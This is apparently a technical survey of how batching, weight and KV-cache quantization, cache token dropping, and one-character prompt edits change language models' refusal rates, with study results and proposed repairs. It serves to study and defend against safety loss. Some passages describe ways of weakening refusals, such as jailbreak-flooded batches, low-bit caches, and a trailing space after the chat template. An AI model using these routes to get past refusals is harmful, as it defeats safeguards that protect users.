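A shared server may process requests from different people together. The text of other requests doesn't enter the calculation for a given prompt. If an attacker flooded the server with jailbreaks to weaken refusals for everyone, any effect on other people's requests would have to come through rounding.

Study C ran 468 safety prompts on the three models from Study A, both alone and with seven other prompts. The other prompts were harmless prompts, jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, or prompts that models usually refuse. The share of safe answers differed by at most 1.06 percentage points from when the safety prompts ran alone, and the kind of prompt they ran with made no detectable difference.

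This is weak evidence that neighbors don't matter, because the study could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 points or more. The researchers could also confirm that the intended prompts shared a batch in only 22.1% of the cases they checked. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) calculates that if jailbreak neighbors lowered the rate by 10 points, but only 22.1% of prompts had such neighbors, the measured drop would be about 2.2 points, too small for the study to detect reliably. The true effect would have to be about 21 points for the study to detect it reliably.

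A few individual labels did change, and 28 of the 31 changes were toward the less safe answer. Kadadekar gives a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 97% for this share. The count excludes the batches with prompts that models usually refuse, where 8 of 11 changes were toward the less safe answer. Including them gives 36 of 42.

The interval is too narrow because it treats the 31 changes as independent. The lab compared all of a prompt's batched replies with the same single reply from running that prompt alone, so one unusual solo reply could produce three of the 31 changes. The lab also saw the data before deciding to test the direction.

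Most of the shift did not involve refusals either. By the report's rates for each type of prompt, harmful requests and jailbreaks account for only about 8 of the net 25 changes toward less safe answers, and the rest came from the questions about stereotypes and misconceptions. Kadadekar's appendix mentions a second model that judged the replies, but the lab's report says no such judge was run and the labels came from phrase matching.

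### Study D: the same cases with batch-invariant code

Study D tested whether the order of arithmetic caused the changes. Kadadekar took 55 cases from Study A in which the score had changed and reran them on an H100, a data-center GPU. With standard vLLM, 22 labels and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant code, which keeps the order of addition fixed, no labels or texts changed. The prompts, models and chip were the same in both runs, so this is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the 22 label changes.

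The rate of 22 in 55 does not estimate how often ordinary prompts change, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already changed once. Of the 22 labels that changed again on the new system, only 15 changed in the same direction as before, so a near-tie can evidently resolve differently on different machines. The result also does not show whether the replies that the batch-invariant code repeated were the safer ones.

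### Why the changes went in opposite directions

Most changes in Study C were toward less safe answers, whereas Study B found 159 changes toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. The reason for this difference is unknown.

The report on Study C suggests that smaller models shift more easily toward compliance, but Study B's data contradict this. For the three models that the two studies shared, Study B found 36 changes toward safer labels and only 7 toward less safe ones. For Llama-3.2-1B, all 10 changed labels in Study A were less safe before the apostrophe fix, while all 11 in Study B were safer.

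Banterhearts Research Lab names the GPU and the random seed as the remaining explanations. The seed is an unlikely cause because greedy decoding involves no random choices. Study B used a server GPU, while Study C used a laptop GPU.

The way the studies counted changes could then turn a few prompts into many changes in the same direction. Suppose a prompt leaves the model almost exactly tied between refusing and complying, and on one chip the model happens to refuse when it runs the prompt alone. Every batch size at which it complies then counts as a change toward compliance. On another chip the model may happen to comply when it runs the prompt alone, so the same prompt yields a series of changes toward refusal. Llama-3.2-1B's 11 changes in Study B could come from as few as four prompts, most of them counted at several batch sizes.

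This would fit the cases in Study D that changed direction, but nobody has tested it. A good test would run the same prompts and software on both chips and count each prompt only once. There is no good evidence yet that batching generally makes models safer or less safe.

### Larsen's study: the same prompt in 20 settings

In December 2025 Larsen published the study mentioned earlier, and revised it in October 2026. Of its 876 harmful prompts, 491 came from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, another standard collection. Each model replied to each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of the four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each reply "refuse", "partial" or "comply".

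Larsen summarizes the 20 labels for a prompt p in the Safety Stability Index, the share of replies that received the most common label:

SSI(p) = max<sub>c</sub>(n<sub>c</sub>) / N.

Here n<sub>c</sub> is the number of replies with label c, and N is the total number of replies. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial replies and 7 compliant ones, so its index is 11/20 = 0.55. An index of 1 means all the labels agree. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if its index is below 0.8, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 labels agree.

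The table gives the average index over all 20 settings and the percentage of prompts that received more than one label. The columns for single temperatures compare only the five seeds.

| Model | Average index | All 20 settings | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
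| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |

The index measures only consistency. Gemma was the most consistent model but had the lowest refusal rate, at 78.5%. Qwen 3 refused most often, at 92.5%, yet tied for the lowest average index.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 such requests, with an average index of 0.568. The model complied in 45.9% of cases, and 89.3% of these prompts were unstable. The average index was 0.862 for hacking and 0.990 for self-harm, although only 15 prompts concerned self-harm. It is often unclear whether reproducing a text does harm, and a model can partly fulfil such a request, for example with a summary. Much of the instability in the benchmark therefore comes from requests that many people would not consider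 dangerous.

### Errors by the judge

A language model used as a judge can label the same reply differently from one run to the next. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge at its default temperature of 1.0, so its labels were partly random.

Larsen measured the effect using prompts whose five replies at temperature 0 were identical character for character. Llama 3.1 8B had 643 such prompts, and the judge gave mixed labels to the replies for one of them. Qwen 2.5 had 154, and the judge gave mixed labels for nine. Judge inconsistency therefore explains at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose labels changed for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0.

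The true number is probably higher. If the judge were as inconsistent on all 876 prompts as on those 154, its inconsistency alone would give about 51 prompts mixed labels. This estimate is rough because prompts with identical replies may be easier or harder to label than the rest. The same calculation for Llama gives about one prompt, so judge error explains very little of Llama's 5.1%.

The measured rate of changed labels also depends on the judge. Larsen also had Llama 3.1 70B label the replies of two of the models, and the two judges agreed on 89.1% of the labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label changed on 32% of prompts with the 70B judge and 27.3% with Claude. When Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed, the combined rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%.

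### From 5–12% to 0.16%

Larsen's results at temperature 0 seem to conflict with Kadadekar's, but much of the difference disappears when they are compared on the same basis. Llama 3.1 8B, at 5.1%, is a good example because judge error seems to have had little effect on its result.

The first difference is that Larsen used three labels, so a move from "refuse" to "partial" counts as a change in his study, whereas Kadadekar's scorer had only two labels for refusals. Larsen rescored the results for all 20 settings with two labels. The average share of prompts that changed fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when he counted "partial" as compliance, and to 11.4% when he counted it as refusal. If the 5.1% rate at temperature 0 shrinks in the same proportion, it becomes roughly 2.3% to 3.6%.

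The studies also compared different numbers of runs. Larsen counts a prompt if any of its five replies has a different label, while Kadadekar compares two replies at a time. Of the 10 possible pairs among five replies, 4 disagree if the labels split four to one, and 6 disagree if they split three to two. Multiplying Larsen's results by 0.4 to 0.6 therefore gives a rate of about 0.9% to 2.2% per pair.

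That range overlaps with the 0% to 2.39% that Study B found in 15 other models, also without a manual review. Most of the remaining difference from 0.16% comes from the manual review in Study A, which rejected 73% of the apparent changes. Nobody has manually reviewed Larsen's replies.

The models and prompts also account for some of the difference. Larsen tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, while Study A's had 1 to 3 billion. Larsen's prompts included the copyright requests. His models could also write up to 512 tokens, twice the limit in Study A, and longer outputs give noise more chances to change the text.

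The calculation is approximate because it assumes that merging labels has the same effect at every temperature, but it does show that the two studies are compatible. At temperature 0, a second run on the same kind of system probably flips between one or two refusals in a thousand and one or two in a hundred, with the higher rates on borderline prompts. These rates are for test collections, and the rate in real traffic could be quite different because it contains a different mix of requests.

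### How many runs each prompt needs

Testers who run each prompt once may get an unusual reply. Larsen measured how often fewer than five runs give the same verdict as the majority of all five at the same temperature. These figures are for Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama judge.

| Temperature | One run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

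Larsen recommends one run at temperature 0, three at 0.3 and all five at 0.7 or 1.0 to exceed 97% agreement with the majority verdict. For a verdict that covers all four temperatures together, ten runs reach 97.8%. These figures are somewhat inflated because the runs being tested also count toward the majority. When all five runs are used, they are compared with their own majority, so their perfect agreement doesn't show that five are enough.

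A majority verdict can also hide rare harmful replies. If a model complies with a harmful request in one run out of ten, the majority of five runs will almost always be a refusal, but someone who sends the request ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. A test meant to catch such cases should report how often the model complied, as well as its most common answer.

Larsen found at least one compliant reply for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. The median number of tries needed to get one was two, which means that for about half of these 454 combinations, the model complied in at least half of its runs. Many of them are requests that the model tends to answer, although Larsen presents the median as a risk even for prompts that models usually refuse.

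### How many prompts a test needs

A low flip rate calls for a large number of prompts. By the formula used earlier for tokens, the chance of seeing at least one flip among n prompts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, if each prompt independently has a probability p of flipping. Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

The review in Study A implies a flip rate of 0.16%. At that rate, a test needs about 1,900 prompts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one flip. A test with 100 prompts would have only a 15% chance. At Larsen's rate of 5.1% for Llama at temperature 0, 58 prompts would give a 95% chance of finding a changed label.

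Finding no flips is therefore weak evidence that flips are rare, unless the test is large. As a rule of thumb, zero flips in n prompts rules out flip rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Zero flips in 100 prompts is compatible with any rate up to 3%, nearly 20 times Study A's estimate.

Measuring the rate takes far more prompts than detecting a single flip. A tester would need about 24,500 prompts to estimate a rate of 0.16% to within 0.05 percentage points. Running 4,900 prompts at five batch sizes is not equivalent, because the same near-boundary prompt may flip at several sizes. The rerun in Study A chose prompts close to the boundary, which makes flips easier to find, but the result no longer estimates the rate for ordinary prompts.

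Testers also have to allow for scoring errors. With 1,900 prompts and an automated scorer like the one in Study A, they would see about 11 changed labels, but only about 3 would be real changes. Reading 11 pairs of replies takes a few minutes, so there is little reason to publish the rate of changes without checking them by hand.

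## Coarser number formats and compressed caches

Changing the batch size shifts a model's numbers by tiny amounts and flips at most a few refusals in a hundred. Quantization shifts them much further because it stores each number with far fewer bits. Depending on the model and the number of bits, it can flip anywhere from almost none to nearly all of a model's refusals.

### How quantization rounds numbers

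Operators quantize models mainly to save memory. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits.

Many operators also quantize the KV cache. For every token in the text, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, both lists of numbers. To write the next token, the model compares a third list, the query, with all the stored keys to determine how much each value contributes. Caching the keys and values avoids recomputing them, but the cache grows with every token and can take up more memory than the weights in long conversations.

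A common method divides the range of a group of numbers into equal steps. With b bits there are 2<sup>b</sup> levels, so the width of a step is

s = (x<sub>max</sub> − x<sub>min</sub>) / (2<sup>b</sup> − 1).

The software rounds each number to the nearest level, so the error is at most half a step. Four bits allow 15 steps. If the numbers in the group range from 0 to 100, each step is about 6.7 wide and the error can reach 3.3, even for a number as small as 5. BF16 would store a number near 5 with an error of at most 0.016.

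Quantization error is also more systematic than the noise from batching. Quantizing the weights introduces fixed errors that affect every token of every reply. Errors in a quantized cache depend on the text, but the same text produces the same errors each time, apart from ordinary rounding noise.

### Refusals lost in eleven models

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) measured how quantizing the KV cache alone affects refusals in 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They left the weights at 16 bits. Their 1,894 prompts came from AdvBench (520), HarmBench (320), XSTest (450), IFEval (541) and a set of 63 that they wrote themselves. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound unsafe, and IFEval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

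The models replied under greedy decoding, and the WildGuard classifier labeled each reply as refusal or compliance. Two people then labeled 200 of the replies without seeing WildGuard's labels, and their agreed labels matched WildGuard's on 94%.

The main measure is ConditionalFlip, the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliance at b bits:

ConditionalFlip<sub>b</sub> = (number of prompts refused at 16 bits and complied with at b bits) / (number of prompts refused at 16 bits).

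The table gives this measure for six of the models on AdvBench.

| Model | Refusal rate at 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.0% | 0.2% | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1% | 2.7% | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% |
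| Qwen-2.5-72B | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

At 8 bits, the losses are about as small as those from batching. Below 8 bits, no single number of bits is safe for every model, and most models go from few flips to many as precision drops by just one or two bits.

Developers usually check a quantized model by its perplexity, which measures how well it predicts ordinary text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(t<sub>i</sub>) ),

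where p(t<sub>i</sub>) is the probability the model gave to the i-th of N tokens. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

Mistral-7B's perplexity rose only from 5.22 to 5.37 at 4 bits, but 50 of its 328 refusals flipped to compliance, which is the 15.2% in the table. Its total refusal rate fell only from 63.1% to 61.9%, so about 44 prompts must have flipped from compliance to refusal. Quantization therefore changed which borderline prompts Mistral refused more than it weakened refusal overall, which an operator comparing only the total refusal rates would have missed.

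The larger losses were easier to notice. Qwen-2.5-7B broke down at 6 bits, where its perplexity jumped from 6.5 to 1,803 and the share of IFEval prompts it handled correctly fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Of 18 direct harmful requests that it had refused, it no longer refused 5 at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. Gemma-2-9B did not break down until 2 bits, where its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 2,589. At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose from 6.4 to 31, but it lost only 1.7% of its refusals. Xu and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as silent, which fits moderate cases such as Mistral's better than the near-total collapses.

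A model that has broken down can refuse more harmless requests while also complying with more unsafe ones. At 4 bits, Qwen-2.5-7B largely lost the ability to tell the two apart. It refused 97.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts, up from 4.8%, and complied with 60.4% of the unsafe ones it had originally refused.

Most of these tests rounded the cache and immediately converted it back to 16 bits, so the researchers also ran Qwen-2.5-7B on 100 AdvBench prompts in vLLM with a real 8-bit cache. They tried two 8-bit floating-point formats. With E5M2, 30 of 99 refusals flipped (30.3%, 95% confidence interval 22% to 40%), and with E4M3, 7 flipped. E5M2 has only two fraction bits, so it divides the range from 16 to 32 into 4 steps, while BF16 divides it into 128. The test shows that the problem occurs in widely used software, but it covers only one unusually fragile model, so 30.3% is not a typical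 rate for 8-bit caches.

### Why refusal might break before perplexity does

Xu and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Perplexity reflects the model's activations as a whole, while refusal seems to depend on a few directions, such as the refusal direction described earlier. If those directions carry little of the signal, a small overall error can still overwhelm them.

They express this with a ratio:

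α = (‖h<sub>S</sub>‖² / k) / (‖h‖² / d).

Here h is an activation with d numbers, and h<sub>S</sub> is its part along the k directions that matter for refusal. The energy of a vector is its squared length, so α compares the average energy per refusal-related direction with the average over all directions. If quantization spreads its error evenly, the signal-to-noise ratio for refusal is α times the ratio for the whole activation. With α = 0.01, an error with 1% of the activation's total energy would be as strong as the refusal signal along those k directions.

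The researchers propose that α lies between 0.001 and 0.01 because values in that range would explain the gap between refusal and perplexity. They inferred the range from the results, so it cannot also count as evidence for the explanation.

The second part of the account is that a few channels, which are positions in a key or value list, have much larger values than the rest. Suppose a layer uses one 4-bit scale for all its channels, and the largest channel ranges from 0 to 100. Each of the 15 steps is then 6.7 wide. A channel that ranges from 0 to 5 fits inside a single step, so its values below 3.3 become 0 and the rest become 6.7. If that channel had its own scale, its steps would be 5/15 = 0.33 wide, and a value of 3.1 would become 3.0. If refusal depends on the small channel, the shared scale loses most of the information the model needs to refuse.

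Errors in the keys cause most of the damage. Quantizing only Qwen-2.5-7B's keys to 4 bits flipped 92.2% of its refusals, while doing the same to only its values flipped 0.6%. In eight of the nine models the researchers studied most closely, errors in the keys alone caused at least 76% of the damage caused by errors in both keys and values.

The two models' flipped replies also diverge from the originals at different points. All 465 of Qwen's flipped replies at 4 bits differed from the first token. Mistral's 50 flipped replies diverged between the first token and the 31st, with a median of the sixth. In both models, the change usually comes within the decisive opening tokens.

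A more direct test gives weaker support. Xu and colleagues measured the quantization error along the refusal direction in each model's most sensitive layer, and found 8.2 times as much in Qwen as in Mistral. But Qwen's total error was about 4.5 times as large, so only the remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from its error being more closely aligned with the refusal direction.

### The Per-Channel Reduction test

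If one shared scale causes the damage, giving each channel its own scale should repair it. Xu and colleagues turned this idea into a test that takes about 35 minutes of GPU time per model:

1. Quantize one layer at a time, leave the others at 16 bits, and find the layer that flips the most refusals. This takes at least 50 prompts.
2. Count how many layers flip more than 20% of refusals on their own.
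3. In the most sensitive layer, compare the flip rate under one shared scale with the rate under a separate scale for each channel. This usually takes 20 prompts.

The third step gives the Per-Channel Reduction, or PCR:

PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with one shared scale).

In Qwen-2.5-7B's first layer, separate scales cut the flip rate from 68.8% to 31.2%, for a PCR of about 55%. In Gemma-2-9B they cut it from 5.4% to zero, for a PCR of 100%.

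The PCR and the number of sensitive layers indicate a failure mode and a repair. One repair, Group-64, uses a separate scale for each group of 64 channels and makes the cache about 3% larger.

| Test result | What goes wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| PCR above 70%, at most three sensitive layers | Outlier channels force a coarse scale on the channels that refusal depends on | Group-64 |
| PCR below 30% | Refusal depends on the outlier channels themselves, which already use the full range of steps | Keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits |
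| PCR above 70%, four or more sensitive layers | Damage builds up across many layers | Keep the worst three or four layers at 16 bits and use Group-64 for the rest |
| PCR from 30% to 70% | A mixture of causes | Combine Group-64 with 16 bits for the worst layers, and check the result |

If nearly every layer is sensitive, the advice is to use more bits throughout.

The repairs often worked well. Keeping Qwen-2.5-7B's first two layers at 16 bits cut its ConditionalFlip at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and made the cache 7% larger. Protecting two layers chosen by how much attention they paid to the prompt only cut it to 88.9%, so the choice of layers matters. Group-64 cut Gemma-2-9B's rate at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%, and Mistral-7B's at 4 bits from 15.2% to 7.3%. Phi-3.5-mini needed 15 layers at 16 bits to cut its rate at 3 bits from 43.8% to 6.9%, which made its cache 47% larger and lost much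 of the memory saved by compression.

The test's ability to predict the right repair is less certain. Xu and colleagues report that its predictions were in the right direction for all nine main models, but they set its thresholds using eight of the models in the study. Some of the repairs they applied also differ from their table. For example, Yi-1.5-9B had a PCR of 50% but received Group-64 alone. On the researchers' own prompt set, Group-64 made no difference for Mistral and made Llama-3.1-8B worse.

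The best evidence is from OLMo-2-7B, which was not in the original set of models. The test selected Group-64 for it, and the repair recovered 97.2% of the lost refusals. No model had a PCR below 30%, so the second row of the table remains untested.

PCR can also be checked against results from KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own scale. At 2 bits, KIVI cut Gemma's ConditionalFlip from 91.8% to 2.9% but Qwen's only from 80.2% to 62.1%, as their PCR values would suggest. DeepSeek-7B's PCR of 87.5% would suggest a large drop too, but KIVI only cut its rate from 85.3% to 66.4%.

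The vLLM result probably has a different cause from the worked example. A floating-point format has finer steps for smaller numbers, so it doesn't round all the values in a small channel to the same number, and its largest errors fall on the outliers. Qwen's middling PCR suggests that its refusals depend partly on outlier channels, and another test supports this. Quantizing only the 5% of channels with the largest values in Qwen's first layer flipped 16.1% of refusals, while quantizing a random 5% flipped none.

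### Quantized weights that pass a quality check

Kadadekar (2026) asked a similar question about weights in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*: can a developer skip the safety tests if a quantized model still writes well? The study compared 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. Forty used GGUF, a file format often used to run models on personal computers, at seven levels of precision. The other 11 used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular methods for storing weights in 4 bits.

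Each version answered the same questions. The quality scores measured how coherent the replies were and how closely they matched reference texts. The safety tests covered refusals, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

Kadadekar calls a version a hidden danger if its quality score fell by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine versions met this definition. A tenth, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, missed it because its quality score fell by 2.12 points.

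| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
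| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions are on the list, but none of the GGUF versions with 4 or more bits are, which suggests that the method matters as well as the number of bits. Quality scores did not reliably predict safety. For each of 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others.

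The losses depend on how the replies are scored. When a language model judged them, the largest change in refusal was 56.82 points for AWQ and 51.36 for GPTQ, both smaller than the largest losses in the table. For Q3_K_S the largest change was 8.18 points, below the 10-point threshold, so the Llama-3.2-1B case in that format is doubtful. Kadadekar reports that all ten cases remained after a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabeled 11,470 replies, but no person checked them.

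Because quality scores missed these cases, the study also looked for warning signs inside 17 of the 16-bit, AWQ and GPTQ versions. It measured each version's uncertainty about its first token, how well its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether its refusal direction had turned. It also measured the error in "safety neurons", which respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. None of the four measures distinguished the dangerous versions from the others.

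The variety of refusal openings, which increased in the dangerous versions, was a simpler and better sign. The change in the number of different openings alone caught nine of the ten cases while clearing about half of all the quantized versions. A score that combined four such features caught all ten. Kadadekar developed and tested the score on the same versions, so it may do worse on others.

### How far the two studies agree

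Both studies found that a model can keep its general quality and lose refusals. They agree less well on the cause.

The safety neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as other neurons, in both the harmless and the dangerous versions. Extra error would be expected if quantization affects refusal especially strongly, but it can't explain on its own why refusals failed in one version and held in another.

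The refusal direction also barely turned. Its cosine similarity with the original direction was above 0.97 in every quantized version, so it rotated by less than about 14 degrees. This rotation is unlikely to be why these models lost refusals.

The geometric account could still hold even if the direction doesn't turn, because quantization error could push individual prompts along a fixed direction, from the refusing side to the complying side. Testing this would require measuring each prompt's position along the direction before and after quantization, which Kadadekar did not do. With only 17 versions, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

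The two studies also introduced different errors, since one quantized the cache and the other quantized the weights. Neither applied the PCR test to quantized weights. The geometric account is a reasonable explanation for some cache failures, but so far there is little direct evidence that it also explains failures from quantized weights.

### When refusal rates rise

Compression sometimes makes a model refuse more. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3 and Gemma-2 with 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights on 313 harmful prompts. At 4 bits, the refusal rate rose from 75.4% to 78.9% for Qwen3-8B, from 70.6% to 72.8% for Qwen3-4B, and from 95.8% to 96.2% for Gemma-2-9B. These changes are small, at most 11 prompts, and the totals don't show how many responses could have flipped in each direction between refusal and compliance.

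They also tested whether the models still recognized danger internally. From the activations at the last prompt token, they estimated which words the model was ready to produce and counted the safety-related ones. They then calculated how often a random harmful prompt had a higher count than a random harmless one. At 4 bits, this figure fell from 0.895 to about 0.854 for Qwen3-1.7B and by no more than 0.006 for the three models above. Even Qwen3-1.7B refused slightly more often at 4 bits, so its weaker recognition did not lead to fewer refusals.

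The rise can be larger when the cache is quantized. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, quantizing the cache to 3 bits raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on HarmBench from 65.3% to 76.6% and Mistral-Small-24B's from 63.4% to 78.1%. These increases don't mean that the models became safer, because Llama also refused 30.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 7.6%, and 12% of its original HarmBench refusals turned into compliance.

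Some of the new refusals may be garbled text, which the study's human labelers counted as refusal and the classifier seems to have counted the same way. At 3 bits, quantizing only Llama's keys flipped 18 AdvBench refusals, but quantizing both keys and values flipped only 8. On 16 prompts that flipped only in the first case, the replies were fluent and averaged 1,137 characters with quantized keys, but averaged 76 characters and made much less sense with both quantized. The additional error had damaged the model's writing without restoring its refusals.

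Earlier studies of quantized weights also disagree. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews them and concludes that quantizing a finished model has no consistent effect on safety. One study it covers found that moderate quantization can improve resistance to jailbreaks and that extreme quantization weakens it. Methods that keep training the model during quantization tended to make it less safe.

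### Dropping tokens from the cache

Another way to shrink the cache is to delete the entries for some tokens. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, tested this on Qwen2.5-3B with 200 harmful requests, each placed after 2,048 tokens of filler. They kept the first four tokens and the last 30% of the cache.

The measured refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% when a program searched for stock refusal phrases, but went from 99.0% to 99.5% when a trained classifier labeled the replies. The two methods labeled 56 replies differently, and a human reader agreed with the classifier's label on 53 of them. Most of these replies gave no harmful help but did not use a stock refusal phrase. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate fell from 96% to 39% with the phrase search and stayed at 100% with the classifier.

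Compression changed how the models worded their refusals much more than whether they refused. On the official HarmBench prompts, though, the classifier also measured a drop, from 97.0% to 92.5%, so some of the loss may be real. A study that relies only on phrase matching could report a large loss of safety when the main change is in wording. The cache experiments by Xu and colleagues avoid this error because they used a classifier.

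The choice of which tokens to keep also matters. SnapKV, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention, left the phrase count for Qwen2.5-3B unchanged at 98.0%. *AnchorKV* (2026) describes a method that favors tokens that help the model recognize harm. The strength of this preference needs careful tuning, because at a very high setting 78% of attacks succeeded, more than with the same compression and no preference.

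### Quantization methods that preserve safety training

Most quantization methods are designed to reproduce the original model's outputs as closely as possible on ordinary text, which gives refusals no special protection. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) adds a second goal of keeping the quantized model unlike the base model, which has had no safety training.

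Their method starts from a common technique for taming outliers. It multiplies the weights W by a matrix T and the activations X by the inverse of T:

WX = (WT)(T<sup>−1</sup>X).

In exact arithmetic this changes nothing, but a good choice of T gives both factors a more even range, so they lose less when the software rounds them. The method chooses T to minimize

L = KL(p<sub>chat</sub> ‖ p<sub>quantized</sub>) − α KL(p<sub>base</sub> ‖ p<sub>quantized</sub>).

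KL measures how far one set of next-token probabilities is from another. The first term pulls the quantized model toward the chat model, using the chat model's 500 most likely tokens. The second pushes it away from the base model, using the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. The constant α sets the strength of this push, and 0.75 worked best.

The table shows accuracy on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. OSTQuant is the strongest of the existing methods in the comparison.

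| Model | 16 bits | OSTQuant | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6% | 57.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0% | 48.9% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 69.4% | 66.5% | 66.8% |

The method recovers about half of the remaining loss for Llama-3.1-8B, most of it for Llama-2-7B and little of it for Qwen2-7B. It took 26 minutes on one GPU for Llama-2-7B, compared with 22 for OSTQuant, and it doesn't slow the finished model.

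These gains are in accuracy on safety questions, and a model can answer such questions correctly and still comply with a harmful request. Wee and colleagues also tuned the method on 128 ordinary Wikipedia passages, which contain few of the opening words that decide a refusal. Someone would have to measure ConditionalFlip to find out how well the method protects refusals. Of the methods described here, the cache repairs by Xu and colleagues have the most direct evidence, because they were tested on the refusals that quantization had flipped.

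*Q-realign* (2026) deals with models that have lost some of their safety training because someone fine-tuned them for another purpose. It uses the quantization step to restore the separation between harmful and harmless requests in the model's activations. The paper reports significantly fewer unsafe replies, with little effect on the model's other abilities. The process takes under 40 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on a single consumer graphics card.

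## Small edits to the prompt

Batching and quantization alter the numbers that a model computes from a fixed prompt. Editing even one character of the prompt can move the input hundreds of times as far as rounding does. People make such edits all the time, mostly by accident.

### How one character changes the tokens

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token, which often includes the space before the word. Rare words and misspellings break into shorter pieces. A typo in "burglary" might replace one token with three or four, and few harmful requests in the model's training data may contain those pieces.

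The model looks up a fixed vector for each token. Rounding a vector to BF16 changes each of its numbers by at most about 0.4%. Replacing the token gives the model a different vector, and two unrelated vectors of the same length are typically about 1.4 times that length apart. Replacement therefore typically moves this part of the input at least 360 times as far as rounding does. If the edit also changes the number of tokens, all the later tokens shift position.

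The distance formula from the first section doesn't apply to changes this large, so researchers have to run the edited prompt and check whether the model switches between refusing and complying.

### A space at the end of the input

*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports that a space at the end of the input often led Vicuna-7B, a chat model derived from Llama, to answer harmful requests. The researchers found this by accident during an unrelated experiment, then tested the space on other open models with 100 requests from AdvBench. The 2025 version by Lin and colleagues covers 14 models. The researchers counted a reply as harmful if it contained no refusal phrase, and the table shows the percentage of such replies for nine of the models.

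| Model | Without the space | With the space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Guanaco-7B | 36% | 100% |
| Llama-7B | 1% | 92% |
| Falcon-7B | 73% | 84% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

The space came after the chat template, right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A user's text ends before that marker, so a user can't add the space by typing one after a question. A developer could add one by accident, and Lin and colleagues point out that the mistake is hard to notice in a long template. An attacker could also add one to a template in a shared software library. The researchers used the space to probe models and did not propose it as a practical attack.

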